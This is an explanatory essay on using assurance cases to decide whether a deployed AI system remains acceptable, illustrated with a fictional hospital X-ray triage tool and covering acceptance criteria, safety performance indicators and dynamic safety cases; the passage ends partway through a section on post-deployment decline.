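# Assurance cases for judging whether an AI deployment remains acceptable

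## What an assurance case adds to monitoring

An assurance case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use under stated conditions. Engineers call it a safety case when the main claim is about safety. Much of the recent discussion of assurance cases for artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the decision to release a system. The same document is also useful after release, when a hospital or a police force has to decide whether to keep using a system.

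Deciding whether an AI deployment remains acceptable requires monitoring, which means measuring and reporting how the system and its surroundings behave, including how often it errs, for whom, and what its users do with the output. Many organisations monitor their AI systems, but it is harder to get from those measurements to a decision. An assurance case is one way to do that.

Safety cases are much older than modern AI. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, traces the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), dates its first formal introduction in Britain to 1965, also for nuclear power. Tim Kelly and John McDermid at the University of York, and Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield at the consultancy Adelard, developed the theory in the 1990s. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal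 logic and made the argument an explicit part of the case. Until then, safety cases had relied almost entirely on running prose, according to the University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation*. It lists defence, railways, cars and medical devices among the fields where safety cases now matter to regulators. The broader term "assurance case" came in as people applied the method to other properties, such as security. The method has also spread to AI since 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention safety cases in their safety frameworks.

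Assurance cases have long been used, but Habli and colleagues, who are themselves safety case researchers, call the evidence for their value poor. The main study of their effectiveness relied on a literature review and interviewees' accounts of their own practice. Critics worry about the cost, and about confirmation bias, since people whose job is to argue that a system is safe may tend to find that it is. Some would rather put the effort into detailed, prescriptive standards. Most other safety activities also lack good evidence, because their effects are very hard to measure.

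### The parts of a case

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British engineers' organisation, defines an assurance case as a convincing argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended "for a defined application in a defined environment". A case for one hospital therefore does not automatically carry over to the next.

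A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the tool misses at most 10% of urgent scans." A statement like "the tool performs well" barely qualifies as one, because two people can look at the same figures and disagree about whether it is true.

Evidence is recorded material that bears on a claim, such as test results, logs and counts. *Annexe 5*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, defines evidence to include information recorded while a system is in use as well as during its development, so monitoring data qualifies.

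The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the main claim, usually through smaller claims. Authors sometimes leave it out. Feakins and colleagues point to a framework for advanced AI that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why that evidence would establish the claim.

Context specifies which software version, patients and equipment a claim covers. An assumption is a statement the case relies on but doesn't support. Writing it down at least gives somebody the chance to notice when it stops being true. The vocabulary varies slightly between documents. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), treats claims and their support through argument and evidence as the essential concepts. Its companion part, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), uses the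 word "inference" for the reasoning step.

A fictional hospital, for example, uses an AI tool to flag chest X-rays that seem to need urgent reading. A radiologist later reads every scan, flagged or not, so the hospital eventually learns which urgent scans the tool missed. Before the tool went live, the hospital set an acceptance criterion, which is a bound that a measured quantity must meet for the claim that relies on it to stand. Under this criterion, the tool may miss at most 10% of urgent scans, both overall and in each patient subgroup the hospital has named, such as women under 40.

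In the first quarter the tool missed 24 of 400 urgent scans, or 6%. Those 24 included 6 of the 40 urgent scans from women under 40, or 15%. With these counts entered as evidence, a small case for the tool might look like this:

- Claim 1: The tool is acceptable for flagging chest X-rays for urgent reading at this hospital.
  - Context: the version of the tool now in use, and this hospital's patients, scanners and staff.
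  - Assumption: the radiologists' later readings correctly identify the urgent scans.
  - Argument: a missed urgent scan delays care, so the tool is acceptable if it misses few of them, if that holds for every named subgroup, and if a radiologist picks up the scans it misses.
    - Claim 1.1: The tool misses at most 10% of urgent scans overall.
      - Evidence: 24 of 400 missed in the first quarter (6%).
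    - Claim 1.2: The tool misses at most 10% of urgent scans in each named subgroup.
      - Evidence: first-quarter counts for each subgroup, including 6 of 40 missed among women under 40 (15%).
    - Claim 1.3: A radiologist reads every scan, flagged or not.
      - Evidence: the department's reading log.

Engineers often draw such a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format from York. Rectangles hold claims ("goals"), parallelograms hold reasoning steps ("strategies") and circles hold references to evidence ("solutions"). Solid-headed arrows run from each claim to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context and assumptions.

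The SCSC warns that using the notation does not make an argument true. The hospital's tree, for example, has the right structure, with evidence under every claim, but the evidence under Claim 1.2 counts against that claim. Claim 1.3 is about the radiologists rather than the software, which fits the whole-system approach to AI in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). A tool that misses 6% of urgent scans poses less risk when someone reads the remaining scans within the day than when nobody does.

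### From a count to a judgement

A monitoring dashboard at the hospital would show "24 of 400 missed", perhaps with a trend line, but staff couldn't tell from that alone whether the miss rate was acceptable. A busy radiologist might think 6% is very good, and the family of one of the 24 patients would probably disagree. The assurance case gives staff something to check the number against.

| | 24 of 400 missed, all patients | 6 of 40 missed, women under 40 |
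|---|---|---|
| Which claim does it bear on? | Claim 1.1 | Claim 1.2 |
| What bound applies? | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Does the claim still stand? | Yes, at 6% | In doubt, at 15% on only 40 scans |
| What follows? | No change on this account | A decision on whether to restrict the tool for this group while staff look into the misses |
| Who answers for it? | The head of radiology | The head of radiology |

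The second column matters for the whole tool because Claim 1 depends on all three claims beneath it. Doubt about Claim 1.2 is therefore doubt about whether the tool is acceptable as the hospital now uses it, even if the overall rate looks good. Staff who monitored only that rate would have no reason to question whether the tool was still acceptable.

A case is also useful when the monitoring figures look good but are misleading. Suppose the department runs short of staff and stops reading the scans that the tool did not flag. The tool's misses would no longer be found, so the miss rate on the dashboard would fall towards zero and an automatic alarm set at 10% would not go off. But claim 1.3 would now be plainly false, and anyone who went through the case claim by claim would see that the counts under the other two claims were no longer meaningful.

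Bloomfield and Rushby make roughly this point in a position paper on AI assurance, where they write that testing is not enough. Engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties they require of it, and they cannot learn any of this from an accurate count of misses alone.

### Does AI governance only observe?

In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026), who works at Teesside University and at an AI assurance business called Ducaltus, argues that AI governance today is mostly "observational", consisting of metric reports, dashboards, audits after the fact and periodic compliance reviews. These make a system's behaviour visible, but in many organisations the process ends with the report. They have not specified when a bad figure should lead to a restriction, who should then reassess the system, or what would count as having fixed the problem.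 Meanwhile, a system with good average accuracy can be failing one group of people badly.

Alsayed makes the same criticism of the best-known frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, the European Union's AI Act and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, and of MLOps, the engineering practice of running machine learning systems in production. As a remedy, Alsayed proposes a layer of "deployment assurance" in which monitoring results are used, with the help of a numerical score, to determine whether a system should continue, continue under restrictions, be reassessed or stop.

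Alsayed offers little support for the charge. When first making it, Alsayed cites two works, NIST's own framework and a 2010 book chapter on safety cases, which can hardly document what organisations do with AI in 2026. The table comparing the proposal with existing frameworks groups them all in one column, with entries such as "partially addressed", and does not examine the provisions of any one of them. The experiments test facial recognition models on a research dataset. They usefully show how a verdict on a model can change with its settings, but they contain no record of what any organisation did when its monitoring found a problem.

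Engineers in older safety-critical fields would raise the more basic objection that they have never separated monitoring from action. Feakins and colleagues describe the usual routine, in which engineers identify hazards, then assess, control and monitor the risks against a stated level of acceptable risk. The engineers document this work, include it in the safety argument, and repeat the process for as long as the system exists. Feakins and colleagues consider continued evaluation after release one of the most basic principles of safety engineering. They cite military equipment, where possible problems are re-evaluated until the equipment leaves service. The ICO likewise expects an assurance case for AI to show what monitoring and reassessment the organisation has set up. On this view, monitoring is already part of the assurance case, and adding a new layer on top of it would only rename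 an existing practice.

The objection looks right as a point about concepts. Part of Alsayed's contrast is true by definition, because monitoring defined as "passive observation" never leads to action. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, defines monitoring far more loosely, as any type of measurement, which allows people to act on the result. Alsayed also accepts that metrics, monitoring outputs and audits remain essential inputs to the decision.

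Assurance differs from monitoring in what people do with a measurement, whatever software they use to produce it. A hospital that keeps its counts in a spreadsheet is practising assurance, at least in a small way, if a written rule requires the head of radiology to review the tool whenever any named subgroup goes above 10%. Buying an expensive assurance platform is still only monitoring if all the hospital does is look at the charts.

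The objection is much weaker as a defence of current AI practice. Nuclear engineers act on what they measure, but that shows very little about whether a hospital with a new X-ray tool does the same.

### Measurements without claims, and cases left on the shelf

Rao and colleagues offer better evidence that Alsayed's complaint holds in practice. They drew on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, with experts from more than ten US federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. One participant found it unclear what to do once someone had detected an anomaly. Another said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. These participants monitor AI systems, or are trying to, but have no agreed claim that a measurement could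 support or undermine.

The remarks are anonymous, and the report mainly concerns generative AI. It counts how often each topic came up, not how many organisations lack a plan. The problem is evidently real, but this material isn't enough to estimate the percentage of organisations that have it.

Without the hospital's 10% criterion, the department would have to argue about whether 15% is bad after someone noticed the 6 of 40 in the first-quarter figures. The vendor might point to the overall rate of 6%, and someone might suggest waiting another quarter, which could be sensible. But everyone would be choosing the standard after seeing the result, and those who wanted to keep the tool would have an incentive to choose a lenient one.

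Worse, the subgroup count might not exist. Workshop participants brought up the "streetlight effect", the tendency to search wherever data happen to be available. A hospital that has written down Claim 1.2 in advance has to collect each patient's age and sex along with the scan, even if the dashboard has no column for them.

The opposite failure is a case that nobody updates. Feakins and colleagues recall that Kelly, one of the York pioneers, was already criticising "safety case shelf-ware" in 2008. They use "paper safety" for a case that serves only as a bureaucratic rubber stamp. AI makes an old case more dangerous to rely on. Safety cases traditionally assume that engineers can assess the risks once, before deployment. In a submission to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, York researchers say this assumption was always questionable and is "clearly invalid" for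 systems that can adapt their behaviour in operation, for example through machine learning.

Feakins and colleagues see a similar weakness in recent safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that much of this literature treats the case as a justification for release, and one prominent framework applies it to a specific "deployment window". They also reject one paper's claim that British military standards require only a single compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. The frontier AI proposals do include continuous monitoring alongside the case, but this helps only if somebody uses the results to update the case's claims.

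Suppose the hospital's vendor supplies a fix after the first quarter, and in the next quarter the tool misses 2 of 40 urgent scans among women under 40. The dashboard shows the miss rate for that group dropping from 15% to 5%, but the assurance case still describes the old version of the tool and lists 6 misses in 40 as the evidence under Claim 1.2. Nobody has recorded whether the claim now holds, which version it covers, or whether the fix made the tool worse for another group of patients.

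## Setting the bounds of acceptable use

Hospital staff could see that Claim 1.2 was in doubt because somebody had written "at most 10%" before the tool went live. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, include a bound like this in their meaning of assurance, which is a rationally justified claim that failures will not exceed some limit. Risk combines a harm's severity with its frequency, so engineers who treat the severity as fixed can limit the risk by limiting how often the failure happens.

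A commitment can look like a bound without setting one. In version 2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to explaining, for models above a certain capability level, how it had mitigated the risks from misaligned goals "to acceptable levels". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for not stating what those levels are. Unless the levels are stated, no later measurement could show that Anthropic had missed them.

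### What to write down before release

The first step is to settle the operating conditions, which are the users, population, equipment, setting and system version that the claims cover. For the X-ray tool these might be version 1.3, the two scanners in the main building, patients over 16, and a radiologist on duty who reads every scan within the day. The size of the deployment can matter too, because ten times as many driverless taxis with the same crash rate per mile will have about ten times as many crashes. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo approves a release, and it includes the planned scale along with the vehicle, the driving conditions and the locations.

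A common mistake is to write conditions so vague that no change in use would breach them. If the hospital had written "for use in clinical settings", it could replace its scanners, open a children's clinic and run the tool overnight with no radiologist in the building, and the assurance case would still appear to apply. Regulations can be vague too. UN and EU rules on automated driving both take human driving as the baseline, but only the EU rule ties its criteria to the conditions each system is designed for. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025) calls the omission in the UN rule a minor weak spot. It could matter a lot, since people crash at different rates on motorways and in city centres.

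The next step is to list the possible harms. The obvious one is missing an urgent scan, but wrongly flagging a scan also pushes another patient down the queue, and radiologists may start to look less carefully at scans that the tool did not flag. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw the boundary of the system too narrowly. They cite a hazard analysis of a system for monitoring prescriptions and another for recognising faces in criminal justice, which found previously unrecognised social hazards in both.

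The hospital's own case has a gap of this kind. A tool that flagged every scan as urgent would miss nothing, so it would satisfy Claims 1.1 and 1.2 even though it would be useless. The hospital needs another claim that limits false flags.

Each harm then needs a claim, and each claim needs an acceptance criterion. The most detailed guidance on this step is AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out its six stages, which cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At every stage the developers collect evidence and fit it into a template argument. The first two stages set the bounds, and Paterson and colleagues show how with a self-driving car that has to detect stop signs:

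1. A missed sign could cause a collision, so the engineers decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are tolerable, for example by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. They estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles, which converts that figure into a tolerable chance of missing any one sign.
3. The camera sees each sign in many video frames, and the car needs room to brake. The requirement therefore becomes correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign is within 80 metres.
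4. They add limits on false detections (under 1% per frame) and on errors in a sign's position (1.2 metres).
5. They translate all this into a score that developers can test, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score combines missed signs, false detections and errors of location, and it must hold across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.

If a later version scores 0.88, engineers can trace the shortfall back to a risk on the road. But the example doesn't show how to get from a competent driver to 95%, and Paterson and colleagues list the definition of precise metrics as an open question. The 95% is also ambiguous. If engineers pool all the frames, a detector that detected 19 of 20 signs in every frame where they appeared but never detected the twentieth would pass, and the car would drive straight through the junction with that sign.

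The last step is to record the assumptions whose failure reopens the case. Developers who follow AMLAS log their assumptions about matters such as the hardware, the sensors and the expected inputs. The hospital might specify that a new scanner model, a new source of referrals or a cut in radiologists' hours triggers a review. It could also list the updates it already expects, so that they don't come as a surprise.

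The completeness of the list of harms is itself an assumption. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that classified a case correctly but marked too little of the tissue on its map. The original hazard analysis did not include this hazard, and its discovery during use led to a re-evaluation of the analysis. Counting missed cancers would not have revealed the problem, because the tool's diagnosis was correct.

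### Ways to choose the number

The hospital's 10% is an absolute rate. Anyone with the counts from enough scans can check it, and it applies to every group in the same way. Its weakness is that someone has to justify the number. A bound of 10% might block a tool that is much better than the process it replaces, or admit one that is worse. It also gives nobody a reason to improve a system that already meets it.

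The second option is to require the system to be no worse than current practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation whose French name means roughly "at least as good overall". Under GAMAB, a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. This requirement is easy to defend to the public, and it recognises that the old practice also hurt people.

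A bound based on the miss rate before the tool was introduced can give a different verdict on the hospital's tool. Suppose referring doctors used to mark urgent requests by hand, and an old audit found that they missed 32 of 400 urgent scans, or 8%. The overall bound would tighten from 10% to 8%, and the tool would still pass at 6%. But suppose the doctors had missed 7 of 40 urgent scans among women under 40, or 17.5%. The tool missed 6 of 40, or 15%, so it would now pass for this group, although it fails the 10% criterion. These women would be no worse off than before, but the tool would still miss their urgent scans much more often than those of other patients.

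The comparison also depends on a baseline that may never have been measured properly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI systems are compared with human or automated predecessors that were never formally certified. If the hospital's old audit overlooked some of the doctors' misses, the tool would have to outperform the doctors to meet the 8% bound. If the audit counted too many misses, a tool that performed worse than the doctors could pass.

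Developers can also choose a baseline that is easy or hard to beat. Waymo tests collision avoidance against a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road, which is a higher standard than the average motorist. It has a separate criterion for pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. But readers can't tell how well a release has to perform, because Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which metrics to use.

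British safety law uses a third standard, under which employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces it, and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the test from a 1949 court judgment. An employer must adopt a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Spending £1 million is clearly disproportionate if it spares five people bruised knees, but not if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150. In less clear cases, an employer may have to pay for a measure even when the cost exceeds the benefit.

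Under ALARP, the hospital might still have to reduce a 6% miss rate, even though it is well inside the 10% bound. Suppose a radiographer could glance at every unflagged scan on the day it was taken, and that this would take 40 hours a quarter and catch 12 of the 24 misses. That is a little over three hours of work for each patient spared a delay, which would be hard to call grossly disproportionate, so the hospital would have to add the check.

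ALARP requires the hospital to keep looking for ways to reduce risk, including measures outside the software. But HSE concedes that there is no simple formula for it, and inspectors normally rely on established good practice, which may not exist for a new technology. A monitoring count alone can't refute the claim that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable, because that also depends on what else the hospital could do and how much it would cost. An upper limit helps here. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major accident hazards, cites a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that divided risk into three regions, one of them unacceptable. The hospital could keep 10% as the boundary of the unacceptable region and apply ALARP below it.

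*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) tries to turn the principle into a calculation. It compares three ways of checking X-rays of welds: a human inspector reads them all, a classifier reads them all, or the inspector reads only those on which the classifier reports one of the two more serious defects. The comparison combines the classifier's results on 246 test images with assumed costs of inspection, repair and failure. Assuming the three types of defect were equally common, the mixed approach was best if more than about 84.5% of welds were sound; below that, it was better for the inspector to read them all. The same classifier could therefore be acceptable at one site and unacceptable at another, so the operating conditions should specify the defect rate.

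Di Francesco and colleagues use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to set the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") point, placing it where further verification costs more than it is worth. Several of them are affiliated with the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), but their stopping rule is more lenient than HSE's, which expects an employer to go on until the costs are grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

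The remaining approach is to have the people affected weigh the benefits against the harms. Patients might accept a higher miss rate if the tool cut everyone's waiting time, but women under 40 might reject it if most of the benefit went to others. This is the only one of the four approaches that gives the people who bear the risk a say. However, it is slow, the hospital has to decide who speaks for whom, and the discussion may not produce a number.

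Developers can combine these approaches. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite system for detecting wildfires that has an absolute target of identifying 95% of active fires, but must also raise no more false alarms than the current alert service, which averages 52 a month. For the hospital, a sensible combination would be a fixed ceiling chosen with patients, a comparison with the old process, and a requirement to keep risk below the ceiling as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

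### Bounds that let bad results pass

A tool can meet an overall criterion while performing very badly for a small group. In the first quarter, the tool missed 18 of the 360 urgent scans from patients other than women under 40. A 10% bound on misses across all 400 urgent scans allows 40, so the tool could have missed 22 of the 40 urgent scans from women under 40, or 55%, and still passed. Claim 1.2 is meant to prevent this, but it covers only the subgroups that someone thought to name.

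The hospital should also set its bounds before it sees the results. After the first quarter, a manager might suggest a looser bound of 15% for small groups, which 6 misses in 40 would exactly meet. Small groups may need different treatment, but a bound chosen to fit a result can't test that result. The hospital may still revise its criteria. HSE accepts tighter or looser controls when sound evidence changes what people know about the size of a risk, and for the hospital that evidence might be a study of how much harm a day's delay does. The hospital should then date the new bound and apply it to later scans, leaving the first quarter's verdict unchanged.

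### From an ethical claim to a miss rate

The reason for giving a subgroup its own bound is ethical. Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument puts an ethical argument at the top of the assurance case. Its main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. To support this claim, developers have to show, among other things, that no group bears only risk and that the system does not entrench existing inequalities.

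Below that sits an argument about the whole system, including the staff and procedures around it. It covers the hazards and has to show that the system stays sufficiently safe both inside and outside its defined operating context. At the bottom are arguments about the AI models, which follow AMLAS when a model has a specific purpose. Each level supports the one above, so an engineer can trace a measurement upwards to the ethical claim it affects. For the hospital, one such chain might be:

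- Ethical claim: no group of patients bears the tool's risks without sharing its benefits.
  - System claim: urgent scans get an early reading about equally often in every named subgroup.
    - Model claim: the tool misses at most 10% of urgent scans in each named subgroup.

Writing the chain out shows that the model claim doesn't guarantee the system claim. A tool that missed 1% of urgent scans in one group and 9% in another would satisfy the model claim, but few people would call that "about equally often". The hospital would have to add a limit on the gap between groups or accept a weaker system claim.

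Habli and colleagues illustrate the link between clinical harm and model design with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can injure patients. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Retraining the model with a penalty for such changes reduced the figure to 8%, which would still fail a criterion of "no worse than current practice". Habli and colleagues describe the result as much closer to the clinicians' behaviour but state no bound, so readers cannot tell whether 8% was good enough.

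The upper part of the argument is the least developed. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that few practical methods exist for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements. Their examples come from different systems, including a robot that helps people dress, and none covers the whole argument from the ethical claim to the test results. Habli and colleagues say case studies are urgently needed.

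### The uncertainty that remains

Even a careful case leaves some doubt about whether its claims will hold. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) analyse what causes this doubt in arguments about autonomous AI systems. They propose additions to conventional safety methods, and claim only that the combination "may go some way to reducing these gaps".

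*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) summarises an earlier account by Simon Burton and a colleague named Herd, in which several kinds of uncertainty combine into "assurance uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about how confident anyone can be that a claim is or will be satisfied. An important source is the open world in which a self-driving car operates. Developers cannot foresee every situation, so they can reduce the remaining risk but never eliminate it.

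Developers can't remove this uncertainty by adding more argument. They could claim to have considered every relevant situation, but their evidence would come from the same limited knowledge that made the claim necessary. A hospital writing its assurance case in 2019 could not have listed COVID-19 among the diseases that would soon appear on its chest X-rays. The uncertainty is probably smaller for a tool in one radiology department than for a car, because the tool faces a narrower range of situations.

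*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tentatively proposes the name "contextual doubt" for doubts about the outside conditions on which a case depends. The hospital can't set an acceptance criterion for an unknown disease, but it can decide before release who will look for scans unlike those in the tests and what they should do when they find some.

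## Linking monitored data to the claims

The X-ray tool's vendor could give the hospital dozens of charts, showing measurements such as scans processed per hour, average urgency score and server uptime. Most would have no bearing on any claim in the assurance case. Staff need to start from the claims instead and choose measurements that could count against them.

### Safety performance indicators

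UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to link monitored data to safety claims using safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI combines a measured quantity, a threshold, and a claim that comes into doubt when the quantity crosses the threshold. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard's definition, which also requires the metric to be "supported by evidence". *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds the exposure, meaning the period or number of events over which to count. Without it, readers can't tell whether "at most two failures" means two in 10 attempts or two in 10,000.

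Herd and Heinemann (2026) explain in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that UL 4600 separates SPIs from traditional key performance indicators. The X-ray tool's average processing time is an ordinary performance figure. It would become an SPI only if the hospital claimed, for example, that the tool flags urgent scans within ten minutes. Ordinary figures such as processor and memory use can also stay normal while a model's performance declines, as Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*.

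Ratiu and colleagues treat a breached threshold as proof that the claim is false. That works for "a radiologist reads every scan", which a single unread scan refutes. It works less well for a miss rate measured on 40 scans, where a few extra misses could be due to chance, so it is safer to treat a breach as evidence against the claim rather than proof. It is never safe to infer that a claim is true from an SPI that stays well within its threshold, because the SPI captures only some of the ways the claim can fail.

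SPIs can be lagging or leading. A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as crashes or missed scans. A leading indicator tracks something that tends to precede failures, such as a car's fail-safes activating unexpectedly. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with later lagging results and recalibrating the leading indicators.

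The hospital might start with these three:

| | Missed urgent scans, women under 40 | Scans not read in time | Scans the tool failed to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 1.2 (at most 10% missed in each named subgroup) | 1.3 (a radiologist reads every scan) | 1.1 (at most 10% missed overall) |
| Threshold | More than 10% in a quarter | Any scan still unread after 24 hours | More than 2% in a week |
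| Data source | Radiologists' readings, matched with the tool's flags and each patient's age and sex | The department's reading log | The tool's server log |
| Delay | Up to three months | One day | Up to a week |
| Type | Lagging | Leading | Leading |

Radiologists find each miss within a day, but the hospital sees only about three urgent scans a week from women under 40. A weekly miss rate for this group would jump between 0% and 33% by chance, so the hospital has to wait for the quarter's total.

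An unread scan may harm nobody at first, but it leaves a patient without protection if the tool was wrong.

The tool can't flag a scan it never scored, perhaps because the file arrived corrupted. If the tool misses 6% of the urgent scans it does score, the overall miss rate reaches 10% once about 4% of urgent scans go unscored. A 2% threshold gives staff time to fix the problem before Claim 1.1 fails.

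### Asking what could defeat each claim

In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) criticise engineers for usually choosing what to monitor by judgement or using whatever data are available. They propose asking, for each element of the safety case, what could defeat it in operation. Each answer is a defeater, meaning a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the reasoning that links them. The engineers then work out what data would reveal the defeater, how to measure them, and what value should trigger a response.

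Their example is a self-driving car whose safety case claims that the object detector meets its safety requirement. One defeater is that the detector performs worse on the road than in tests, so the engineers monitor missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles across the fleet. The trigger is a rate 10% above the rate in testing. The detector comfortably beat its requirement in testing, so the trigger goes off while the detector still meets the requirement. The engineers also monitor change reports, because a changed sensor could make the old tests irrelevant, and check whether anyone has calibrated the camera in the past six months.

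For the hospital, the exercise might produce:

- Claim 1.1 relies on counts from version 1.3 of the tool.
  - Defeater: the vendor installs a new version.
  - Monitor: the version number in the server log.
  - Trigger: any version the hospital has not approved.
- The case assumes that the radiologists' later readings correctly identify the urgent scans.
  - Defeater: radiologists look less carefully when they see no flag, and overlook the same urgent scans as the tool.
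  - Monitor: a second radiologist, who can't see the flags, rereads a random sample of unflagged scans.
  - Trigger: any urgent scan that both the tool and the first radiologist missed.

The rereading monitor is probably the more valuable of the two. If radiologists overlooked the same scans as the tool, the recorded miss rate would fall and all three indicators in the table could look fine.

When a trigger fires, engineers assess which claims it affects, then either act or document a rebuttal explaining why the case still holds, for example that the extra misses happened in freak weather that is unlikely to recur. They need this discretion because many triggers are deliberately set to fire early. But rebuttals also make it easy for anyone who wants to keep the system running to dismiss a breach, and a hospital that rebutted every breach would in effect have no thresholds.

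The method finds only defeaters that somebody can foresee. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate it with a simplified example and leave evaluating the resulting monitors in operation to future work.

### Dynamic safety cases

The hospital also needs a way to revise the case when a threshold is breached. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015) proposes connecting monitoring to changes in the argument. In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Denney says a safety case should be "an active document you use to govern your activities".

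Habli's slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, based on the 2015 paper, describe a cycle of four activities. Engineers identify where the case is uncertain, monitor data that bear on those uncertainties, analyse what the data imply for the claims, and respond by changing the system, the case or both. Software could carry out some responses. One of Habli's example rules removes the parts of an argument that depend on light traffic once traffic exceeds a stated density. Another gives an engineer an urgent task to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim falls below a set level. This second rule requires a method of updating that confidence numerically.

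A similar rule could mark Claims 1.1 and 1.2 as unsupported whenever the X-ray tool's version number changes, until staff enter new counts. After the vendor's fix, the old version's 6 misses in 40 would no longer count as current evidence.

*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) summarises the traditional view that an argument needing updates after operation was invalid to begin with. This view has some merit, because if staff edit the case every time practice changes, the case will always match the practice, however unsafe the practice becomes.

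Denney and Pai deal with this risk by measuring changes against an approved baseline. They are concerned about "practical drift", in which people relax a safeguard to save time, see no harm, and then relax another. Their example is an aircraft that steers along the runway using a camera and a neural network. One safeguard, which switches the network off when its steering can't be trusted, worked in 24 of 32 flight tests. Denney and Pai set an indicator of at most 2 failures in 10 taxiing operations.

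In the example, the airport then delays the switch-off to get aircraft off the runway sooner, and the safeguard fails 4 times in 10. The estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000 but stays in the same risk category. After the airport also relaxes the emergency braking, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the baseline and above the permitted level, even if no aircraft has left the runway yet. The example uses invented numbers to show how two seemingly harmless changes can together make the risk unacceptable.

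Denney and Pai keep counting failures against the original requirement, even after the airport has relaxed the safeguard. The hospital should do the same. If radiologists started leaving unflagged scans over the weekend and someone changed the 24-hour threshold to 72 hours to match, the breaches would disappear from the record even though patients were still waiting.

### Checking the indicators

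Ratiu and colleagues suggest monitoring the indicators themselves with eight "meta-SPIs". Two look for gaps in coverage, where a loss occurs without warning from any lower-level indicator, or a high-level claim fails while the indicators below it look fine. Three look for problems in the analysis, where new breaches arrive before staff have finished analysing the last one, staff find no cause, or breaches keep recurring and the other data don't explain them. The remaining three cover the response, where a fix fails to stop further breaches, revised indicators still fail to predict trouble, or restrictions on the system prove too weak.

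The hospital could have found such a gap in its first quarter. Suppose staff had read every scan on time and the tool had scored nearly all of them. Both leading indicators would have looked fine even though the tool missed 6 of 40 urgent scans among women under 40. Staff would then know they had no early warning for this type of failure, and might start tracking the tool's scores for this group's scans.

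These checks should take little effort, since they mostly use records that staff already keep. But the check for unpredicted losses works only after a loss has happened. Ratiu and colleagues call their set incomplete and have not yet validated it.

### Evidence that a case can lapse after release

This effort is justified because systems that pass their tests can get worse after deployment. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. All four had met their acceptance criteria before release, and nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds during the study.

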